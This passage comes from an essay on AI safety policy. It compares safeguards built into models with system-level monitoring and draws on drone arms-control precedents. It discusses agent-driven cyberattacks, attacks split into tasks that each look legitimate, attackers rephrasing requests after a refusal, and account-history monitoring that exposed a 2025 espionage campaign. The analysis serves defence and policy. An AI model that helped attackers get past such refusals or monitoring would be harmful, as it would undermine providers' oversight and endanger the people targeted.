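Their view is close to normal practice in safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout and speed limits. Work on the most advanced AI models usually considers dangers that don't depend on one application.

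Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements are unhelpful. This is surely right, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that testing and training models for safety were worthwhile. The development of agents since then supports a stronger reply.

An agent often sees much more than a model that writes a single email. It may open the web page, read the stolen files and plan the next step, so the model has more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing. A long attack also gives it many chances to object. If a model independently recognises and refuses 5% of the requests in a 20-step attack, the attack will get through without a refusal only about 36% of the time. (The attacker can rephrase and try again, so the real protection is weaker.)

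The strongest models are also hard to replace. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, only Mythos Preview succeeded, so a refusal by that model could have forced an attacker to use one less likely to succeed. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Their method for comparing risks is still sound, but it may give a different answer for the models of 2026.

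The espionage campaign of 2025 supports parts of both arguments. Each task Claude carried out looked legitimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. But Anthropic was able to detect the campaign because it hosted the model. The essay argues that such monitoring is easier than building safety into a model, since an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account together.

An account's history can contain far more evidence that the account is hostile than any single request does. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the account is hostile to only about one in 5,000. Fourteen independent requests raise it to about 62%, because each one doubles the odds. Real requests aren't independent, so an investigator would need more of them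 to reach the same probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for outputs that look harmless and have many ordinary uses. It is weaker for long attacks that only a few models can carry out and in which the model has information about much of what is happening.

### Where the comparison with drones fails

Converting a drone into a weapon takes longer than converting an AI agent into one. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper about the military uses of base models, points out that outsiders are more likely to notice a slow conversion. Arming the TRV-150 drone took months, but an operator can make an agent that tests the company's own network attack a stranger's by changing the target, and outsiders may see nothing.

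Models are also much easier to copy than drones. Seizing a drone leaves a gang with one fewer, but deleting a copy of a model achieves nothing if its owner has another. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, which should work well if the developer hosts it. For a downloadable model, a recall could remove the official file but not the copies on other people's computers. Nearly all control over such a model has to come before its release, as it does with targeting computers that work without a radio link.

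Even when a model's weights are free to download, the processors to run it are scarce. An attacker who wants to run a large model quickly needs expensive hardware and has to buy or rent it from someone. Hickey considers computing power the most promising AI input for distinguishing civilian from military activity, although the same processors can serve both.

Controls on an AI agent's tools are easier to avoid than controls on rocket launchers, because a capable model can write tools it lacks. A rule on network scanners would cover a commercial scanner but not one that the agent wrote during the attack and then deleted.

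One lesson from drones that also applies to AI agents is to control the part that is hardest to replace. For the TRV-150, that was the guided rocket. For the most capable hacking agents, it is usually the model, since many of the tools are free and only a few companies can train a model of that quality. This holds at least until someone publishes the weights of an equally good model.

The MTCR's rule on trading payload for range is also worth copying. It requires officials to judge a drone by what an owner could do with it, and the EU code similarly tells developers to test models with realistic tools. Models are harder to assess this way, because a drone's range follows from its fuel and weight, while nobody can calculate in advance what a new scaffold will add to a model's capabilities.

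Approving each part separately is no safer for AI than for drones. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies, with results from one feeding into the next. The first estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and the third uses that estimate to decide when to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. An update could make the first system more accurate for elderly patients but make the warnings less reliable, because the third system's developer tested it with the old estimates. Neither company would have done anything wrong, and the hospital might not find out until a warning came too late.
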